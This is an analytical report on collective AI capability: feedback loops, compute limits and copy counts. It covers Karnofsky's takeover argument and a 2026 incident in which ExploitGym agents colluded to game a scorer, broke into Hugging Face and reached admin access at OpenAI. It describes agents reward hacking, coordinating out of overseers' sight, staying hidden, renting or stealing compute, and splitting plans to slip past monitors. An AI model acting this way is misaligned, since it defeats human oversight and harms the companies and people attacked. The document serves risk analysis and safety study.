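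More capable models are not enough on their own either. If AI learns to do more tasks but the chips can't run any more of it, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more work. Tadepalli concludes that a self-sustaining explosion needs both more capable AI and more AI labour from the same chips.

Tadepalli estimates two rates of return, both of which must exceed 1 for recent progress to be fast enough. Each doubling of all the research done so far produces about 1.07 doublings of AI labour (plausible range 0.45 to 2.52) and about 3.45 doublings of the limit that human tasks place on output (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion happened in 49 per cent of simulations that drew values from these ranges. In 80 per cent of them, the growth of AI labour was the weaker of the two. So if these estimates are right, the likely obstacle is too few copies rather than too little ability.

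The estimate for ability depends on the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Tadepalli has to assume that the trend in these lengths, which come mostly from software tasks, reflects how quickly AI is taking over AI research. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to train models and run experiments, which may be the input that extra copies are least able to supply.

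### Experiments and waiting times

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computation. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a year, a million copies working as researchers can debate which 100 to run, but they can't run more than that. Running the copies also uses chips that could have run experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted their spending strongly towards computation. Whitfill and Wu used the size of that shift to estimate the elasticity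 of substitution. If it is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

Two ways of measuring computation led to opposite conclusions about whether researchers can replace it. With the raw amount of computation, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which suggests that they can. With the number of experiments at close to the size of the best models, it was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all. The conclusions differ because the best AI models keep growing. If a laboratory gets five times as much computation for research while its largest models come to need ten times as much, it can run only half as many full-size experiments.

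If researchers can't replace experiments, an intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. More efficient software doesn't stop experiments from limiting progress, because a laboratory will also use it to train better models, and full-size experiments then have to be correspondingly larger.

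The evidence for this pessimistic result is weak because it comes from only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used a third as much computation as training for every company and year, which in effect fixed the number of full-size experiments. They say this assumption could make the result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments took the rest.

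Better researchers might also need fewer or smaller experiments. If results from experiments a thousandth of full size carried over reliably to the largest models, the laboratory could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed saving doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. The copies would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as the best models grew. Small experiments also have limits. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which gives large gains with a lot of training computation and fairly small ones with little. A laboratory that tested it only at small scale might have underrated it.

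Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues put the longest current runs at three months or more. Ord calls the time from one improved system to the next the "generation time". In Chalmers's speed explosion, each generation takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. If a generation can never take less than three months, there can be at most four a year, and A can't become infinite in any finite time.

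Growth could still be extremely fast. If each generation squared the previous score on some scale, a system that started at 10 would reach 100 million in three generations, or nine months. Copies might also shorten the wait by repeatedly giving an existing model extra training instead of starting from scratch each time. Nobody knows how much they could improve a model this way.

### Improving the group without changing the weights

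In the cases described so far, nothing improves until the copies produce a new model or more efficient software. Genewein and colleagues describe a broader set of feedback loops, which they compare to the ways humans became more capable.

| Kind of recursive improvement | What gets better | Human comparison | Does it need new weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Code, model designs and chips | Genes | Usually |
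| Memetic | Reusable knowledge and tools | Culture | No, but training can add the knowledge to the weights |
| Cooperative | Division of labour, with the savings reinvested | Specialised occupations | No |

AI laboratories mainly hope to automate genetic improvement. It affects what a system could do with ideal data and unlimited computation, and how efficiently it uses the data and computation it has. Genetic changes take many thousands of years in humans, but an AI that can edit its own code might make one in an afternoon.

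Memetic improvement happens when one piece of work saves effort on the next. Suppose a copy writes a program that finds mistakes in other programs. Every copy can then use it to write more reliable tools, including a better version of the program itself.

The results of memetic improvement can also end up in the weights. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations and found better moves than its neural network would have suggested without searching. The network was then trained to suggest those better moves, which improved the next search. The design stayed the same, but the weights improved until the program was superhuman. In this case, existing abilities and a lot of computation produced a better model, as Bostrom's claim requires.

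Chess made this unusually easy because the rules determine who has won. Genewein and colleagues suggest that self-improvement may stall or go wrong without an equally reliable way to judge the results. They cite evidence that models get worse when repeatedly trained on their own unfiltered output. Copies that can't tell good research from bad could fill their shared memory with mistakes they are confident about.

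Cooperative improvement comes from specialisation. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming and hunting, even with every physics book of his time. Specialisation counts as recursive improvement only if the group puts the resources it saves back into itself. If better specialisation cuts the computation needed for each job by 5 per cent a month, and the group uses the freed computation to run more copies, after a year it can do about 1.85 times as much work on the same chips. Simply adding members to a group doesn't compound in this way.

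It is unclear how much AI copies can gain from specialising. Human specialists differ because each has spent years learning a trade. AI "specialists" today are often the same model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues think groups of them often gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation. If a copy can take over another's job by reading its notes, there may be little advantage in keeping each copy on one job.

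Still, a group can become more capable through memetic and cooperative improvement while all its copies keep exactly the same weights. Qi and colleagues' market of agents improved in both ways on a small scale. These improvements can also help the group develop a better model, because good tools and a sensible division of labour make it a better research team. They may also supply some of the skills that the copies lack in Tadepalli's model. For example, a copy that can't reliably analyse an experiment may be able to do so with software that another copy has written.

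### Selection among imperfect copies

A population can also change without anyone trying to improve it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will act on AI systems much as it does on living things. Selection requires systems that differ from each other, pass on their features and vary in how successfully they spread. It can't act on identical copies, but copies soon acquire different instructions, tools and notes, and their users may train them further for particular jobs.

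Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent not to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has more options, so it may make more money. Competitors may then copy it, even if they don't understand why it does well or want its looser rule to spread.

Selection can work quickly when generations are short. Suppose one copy in a million has a feature that lets it leave 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others. After about 145 generations, its descendants will make up half the population. That takes less than five months if a generation lasts a day, but more than 3,600 years if it lasts 25 years, as in humans. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems might one day modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

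However, selection is an unreliable way to get from many copies to a better model, because it favours whatever spreads, which may not be intelligence. A small model that runs on cheap computers could outnumber a much smarter one that needs a data centre, much as bacteria outnumber people. Selection also depends on a source of useful variants. A random change to a file of billions of weights will probably do nothing or cause damage, while a deliberate change to the instructions has a reasonable chance of helping. Hendrycks's case is based on reasoning about competition and on hypothetical stories, not on experiments with populations of AI agents.

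### How much AI research does AI already do?

AI companies already use large numbers of copies in their own research. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic figures showing that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

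These are a company's measurements of its own product, and they don't show how much faster the research went. As a rough estimate, Tadepalli's formula implies that if AI could do 26 per cent of research tasks and nothing else, even unlimited copies would only slightly more than double total output. The actual effect could be larger, since AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent.

The copies' skills are uneven. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. The models it released in 2025 made better decisions than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Models also tend to beat people at well-defined optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can complete in hours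 or days.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They multiplied three quantities:

**return to research × effect of ability on research effort × effect of software on ability**

Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1. They set the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They used 6.5 for the effect of software on ability, which means that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to accelerate, each extra point would therefore have to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

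They estimate that each point on the index has actually increased engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between that model and Claude Opus 4.8, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

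Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Some of it may also have come from using many more copies rather than better ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic's use grew in a similar way, better models contributed less than 9 per cent per point.

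But an average over more than a year can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe each new point is now worth more than earlier ones, and Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably close to the threshold. Crossing it might produce only a temporary spurt, because of a limit like the one in Amdahl's law. If AI makes one of two equally costly training processes 100 times cheaper but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half.

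### Copies outside a laboratory

An AI company has chips, data, staff and a training system that works. Copies running on scattered rented computers may have none of these, and would find it very hard to train a large model from scratch. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the model does, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand Nvidia H100s would need at least 69 days, and eight would need at least 24 years. Slow connections between scattered computers would make training take even longer.

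Copies could try to earn the money for the hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop for ordinary AI companies, which sell the use of their models and spend the income on more chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the training run would cost at least $5 million, and probably two or three times as much, because chips never reach their theoretical speed. If experiments used nine times as much computation as the final run, as in the estimate for OpenAI, the whole project could cost more than $100 million. Copies that used published methods could skip many of the experiments, but they would still need to do every essential research task themselves or hire people for the ones they couldn't do.

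Adding to an existing model's training takes much less computing power. Training the same model on another 10 million tokens would take eight H100s about 13 minutes at their theoretical speed, or a couple of hours at a tenth of that speed. This could teach the copies a new skill or correct a common mistake, but it is unlikely to turn an ordinary model into a brilliant one.

Memetic and cooperative improvement need even less, because copies can exchange notes, tools and instructions over an ordinary network and divide up the work however they like. They can also rewrite the software that gives the model memory and access to tools. Ord counts this as one of the possible feedback loops. Selection might have a stronger effect outside a laboratory, where nobody would regularly replace all the copies with the same official version.

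The easiest way for the copies to get much better weights may be to use someone else's. Several companies publish the weights of strong models, and a copy with access to enough chips could download one and run it with the copy's own notes and instructions. The population would then have more capable members without having done any AI research.

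## Can a population of copies be dangerous without becoming smarter?

In Bostrom's account, an AI takes over by outthinking people. Its "cognitive superpowers" let it break into computers all over the world, manipulate people, invent cheap and powerful weapons, and make plans that nobody can anticipate. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected many readers to find this convincing, but thought AI could be dangerous without such powers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone on Earth if there were enough of them and they worked together.

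### Enough copies to rival humanity

Karnofsky set aside the question of why AIs might attack and asked only whether they would succeed. He imagined a system, built around 2036, that could do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each running copy:

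**10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years**

The computation used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the developer's chips took to train the system. Chips that took three months could run almost 1.3 billion copies at once, while chips that took two years could run about 160 million.

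The copies could then multiply by earning money to rent more computers, or by finding ways to run more copies on the computers they had. Karnofsky thought this could quickly bring their population into the billions. He compared them to a planet of highly skilled humans, as populous as ours and growing fast, who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

Karnofsky expected a large population of AIs to find a way around attempts to switch off their servers, although he agreed that such attempts would make things harder for them. The copies would need at least one "headquarters", where they could run computers and build equipment without interference. They might bribe or threaten people into renting one for them, or use their employer's servers for their own purposes while appearing to work normally. Until they were strong enough to win, most of them would behave well, much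 as people who hope for a revolution avoid hopeless attacks on the government.

He also doubted that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check. That works only if the AIs side with their owners. If they all side with each other, the outcome depends on how many AIs there are compared with people, and what resources each side has.

Human organisations have already done everything in this story, including making money, recruiting allies and developing weapons. The argument therefore doesn't require any ability that humans lack, though every copy must have nearly the full range of human abilities from the start, including long-term planning and original research. The copies start out no smarter than people, but a population that can develop new weapons and more efficient software can probably develop better models too. Its numbers give it a strong starting position, and much of the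 danger then comes from its indirect reach, meaning what it could do by first building smarter systems.

The other large assumption is that the copies cooperate. Hundreds of millions of people have never agreed on anything so risky. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily, because whatever in the weights turned one of them against humans would be in all the others.

### An AI that only imitates people

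Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, consider an AI that has learned only to imitate human goals and ways of thinking. They write that it could still become more capable than humans, because it can run many instances of itself in parallel and pass information between them very quickly. If it also had an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation, or ordinary human moral flaws, it could be a serious danger.

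This claim is about group ability and gives no reason to think that any one copy would be brighter than the people it imitates. Copies that share errors or have to wait for each other gain less from numbers, and how much they gain also depends on the task. Breaking into computers suits a large group unusually well, because there are many possible targets, the copies can try them all at once, and a copy that gets in usually knows it. As in a search for a proof that a computer can check, a small chance of success per attempt is enough. Winning the trust of one head of state is different, because a thousand simultaneous attempts would probably ruin the chance of success.

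Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could limit what an AI agent knows, what it may do and how far ahead it can plan, and use a separate, trustworthy AI to block harmful actions. These precautions would make each copy less dangerous, but a check on individual actions might miss a plan that a thousand copies had divided into harmless-looking pieces.

### How many copies could anyone run?

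Karnofsky gets 300 million copies by assuming that 10¹⁴ operations a second are enough to do one human's work. But a model that has to think at length before each step gets less done per hour, so it needs more computation to replace one person. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a post responding to Karnofsky's estimate and others, argues that the first AIs to match top human experts may need so much thinking time that their developer can run only a few.

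The post illustrates this with a rough calculation. Suppose a developer has $15 million worth of computing power an hour, a top expert costs $300 an hour, and an equally good AI costs ten times as much, or $3,000. The developer can then run 15,000,000 / 3,000 = 5,000 copies at a time. They work round the clock, about four times as many hours as a person, so they do the work of 20,000 experts. Karnofsky's figure is 15,000 times as large.

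The shortage might not last. The post estimates that the cost of a given level of ability had recently fallen about 20-fold in a year, and expects it to fall faster as AI does more of the research. If it fell 50-fold a year, the equivalent of 20,000 experts would become a million within a year. In a reply to a comment, the author suggests that the shortage might last three months or less. This is hard to reconcile with a 50-fold annual fall, which would raise the number to only about 53,000 in three months.

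Prices from 2025 and 2026 somewhat support the idea of a brief shortage. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for it. By that estimate, the AI was 5 to 100 times cheaper. The cost of scoring about 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 fell from roughly $20,000 a task to 30 cents in less than two years.

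Even the Erdős problems don't look expensive by this standard. Epoch AI's attempts with GPT-6 Astra must have cost at least $170,000, including all the failures, and solved five problems. That is about $35,000 each, or less than 120 hours of an expert's time at $300 an hour, for problems that mathematicians had left open for decades. But Astra failed on the other 63, and we can't use prices to estimate the cost of solving a problem that a model can't solve at all. The objection concerns the first AI that matches top experts at everything, so prices for what AI can already do can't refute it. They do suggest that the cost of a task soon falls once a model can do it.

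Denain and colleagues also estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run in 2025, counting only work that AI could already do. Like Chan and colleagues, they divided the company's daily tokens, about 19 trillion by their estimate, by the number needed for a day of human work. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so this method gives 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks instead gives only 2.4 million to 24 million. They combined the two methods to get an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 400,000 and about 300 million.

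Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need far more hardware than existed then. At his figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second per copy, running them for a year would take about 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models could do about 10²⁵ operations a day, so they would need about 270 years to do that many. The same chips could run about 1.2 million human-level copies at once, if anyone had such a model.

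The table lists these figures alongside two forecasts, one from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* and one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Counting AGIs*.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | Human-level copies that could run for a year on the computation used in training, around 2036 | 300 million |
| Aschenbrenner | Human equivalents when AGI arrives | Perhaps 100 million |
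| Epoch AI | Digital workers at OpenAI in 2025, on tasks AI could already do | 7 million |
| AI 2027 | Superintelligent copies at one company at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human | 1 million |
| *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* | Equivalents of top experts at one company, if each costs ten times as much as a person | 20,000 |

The lowest figure is too small to support Karnofsky's argument, since 20,000 experts could not overwhelm humanity by numbers. They could still make a large difference to AI research, because they would outnumber the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI estimates at around 10,000.

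The objection also makes the situation look worse. If extra thinking time makes a model more capable, a developer with enough chips to run millions of expert-level copies can instead run fewer copies at a level well above any expert. Karnofsky similarly said in a footnote that the developer might run fewer copies of a larger model. A huge population of merely human-level copies may therefore never exist for long.

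### Copies that have to find their own computers

These estimates count copies that a company runs on its own chips. Cold Takes also describes a world in which people limit human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. To build a large population there, an AI would have to break into servers, make a few copies of itself, recruit human helpers and earn money for more hardware. This process, called autonomous replication and adaptation, is much harder than waiting for a company to create the population.

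By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, or about 15 digital workers per chip. The rough cost estimates in the table assume the same number of workers per chip and a rent of $3 per chip per hour.

| Digital workers | H100 chips | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 100,000 | 6,900 | $180 million |
| 7 million | 480,000 | $12.6 billion |
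| 300 million | 21 million | $540 billion |

The number of digital workers is so uncertain that these costs could be nearly 20 times too low or more than 40 times too high. Scattered rented machines would also be less efficient than a large company's data centres. Still, a few hundred copies would cost about as much as a small business, while a population large enough to rival humanity would first have to take over a large part of the economy.

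Escaped copies doing honest work might multiply much more slowly than they would if they earned human wages. A copy that can debug software would earn $50 an hour only if its customers had no cheaper option. If GPT-5 does the same work for a few dollars, an escaped copy has to match that price. That would still cover the server rent, about 60 cents per hour of work at the table's rates, but it would leave far less to spend on new copies. Karnofsky pointed out that where people have kept AI scarce, an escaped AI has little competition for server space and could sell its work for more. He quoted Carl Shulman, who described such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", and thought it was in many ways more dangerous than one full of AI.

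Stolen computing power costs nothing, and there are many places to steal it from. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories, so protecting a few companies' data centres would leave most of it exposed. But a thief has to stay unnoticed on machines that other people are using.

Copies inside a laboratory have none of these problems, because the company provides the chips, pays for the electricity and starts new copies whenever it has work for them. Guarding the weights against theft does not reduce the danger from copies that the company itself runs.

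### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a population of this kind attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

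OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It intended each agent to work alone. About 30 to 40 per cent of the test's tasks have no valid solution, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one discovered that it could leave messages for others in a software store they all used. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

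Nearly all of the agents were copies of one unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, according to a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The group soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. But its members had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had found their answers. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have had perfect scores just by handing in their answers.

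The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 700 agents took part, most of them looking for information about the scorer. They obtained private data and spread through parts of the company's systems. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the attack did no major damage to the company's systems or its customers.

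### What the numbers contributed

Individual agents made the main breakthroughs. One found working login credentials on 10 July, and the next morning it found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon, another agent gained much deeper access. A single copy could therefore take each of these steps, at least with the help of notes from others. Having many copies made it more likely that one of them would find each step, as repeated attempts by a single copy would. It also meant that hundreds of agents could use a discovery within hours. METR counted 533 agents as already active on the message board, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined the attack.

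The clearest benefit of having many agents came from experiments that a lone agent could not have done. An agent's run ended when it handed in its answer, so it could never see what the scorer did next. In a group, an agent near the end of its budget could leave behind a small program that reported to the others after its run ended. One such program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Other agents agreed to break their own test programs so that the group could see what happened, even though this would probably make them fail their task.

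This seems to be an exception to Katja Grace's view that a comparable fast system could do anything a group can. A single agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its own run, however fast it thinks. A smarter agent might have found the answer another way, or noticed that it didn't need it.

The agents also organised themselves. The one that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with a much larger budget, which then handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents set up personal mailboxes and rules about who could change shared files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began using digital signatures.

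But the organisation often worked badly. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another asked for its work to be left alone, but somebody overwrote it. The group never overcame its mistake about the scorer. Adding more agents didn't help, which isn't surprising, since nearly all of them were copies of one model and relied on the same paper.

METR thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones alone. But it adds in a footnote that it is hard to know how difficult some of the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped rather than distracted. The group didn't find a general way past the scorer in the days METR studied.

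To measure what communication added, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks with the same total computation but no way to exchange messages. OpenAI's test accidentally came close to including this comparison, since tens of thousands of agents started and only about 1,200 are known to have used the board. However, METR analysed only the agents that used it. Comparing them with the others would also be imperfect, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for a way to cheat and so to find the board. METR also could not run new experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

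The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of their more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. An OpenAI researcher also told them that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents during some of their training. If so, their readiness to help each other may have come partly from that training, and an equally large group of copies without it might have achieved much less.

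The incident also provides little evidence about self-replication. OpenAI started the agents and supplied their computers, so no agent had to copy itself for the group to grow to 1,200.

### Does the form tell us how severe the danger is?

Bostrom's forms don't rank systems by danger, and a group can be dangerous even if no member is smarter than a person. The agents in July were nowhere near a collective superintelligence by his definition, but they still broke into a real company. How much harm they did depended heavily on things his forms leave out, such as the target's security and the agents' aims. 80,000 Hours warns that future harms could be far more serious, for example if a swarm chose a target with weaker security. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, because they were concentrating on the automatic scorer. With the same skills, they would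 have been harder to catch if they had tried to hide from people.

Each copy still needs a minimum level of ability. A thousand copies of a model that knew nothing about computer security would not have broken into Hugging Face. Above that minimum, a large group of copies can attack in many places at once and carry on when some of them stop.

A group's work can outlast all its members, and this doesn't require better weights. According to 80,000 Hours, agents in a separate test later found access keys that the July group had left behind, and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI noticed this on 19 July, and only then discovered the attack on Hugging Face. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) describes two later generations of agents that took over the work and went undetected for weeks.

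Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks numbers and quality would both matter in a takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compares the attack with the simpler cheating that AI agents were doing six months earlier, usually alone. Her personal impression is that the attack is more than halfway from there to a full takeover. Her reasons include its scale and the cooperation between agents, as well as their more ambitious aims and greater deceptiveness.

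She describes a path in which agents first set up a hidden group inside an AI company. As the company builds more capable models, the group recruits them to help it hide and grow. As the company hands over more of its work, the group gains control of the development of later models. Governments and armed forces may by then depend on those systems too. The original group needs enough skill to stay hidden, but it doesn't need to be superintelligent or to train better models itself, because the company is already training them.
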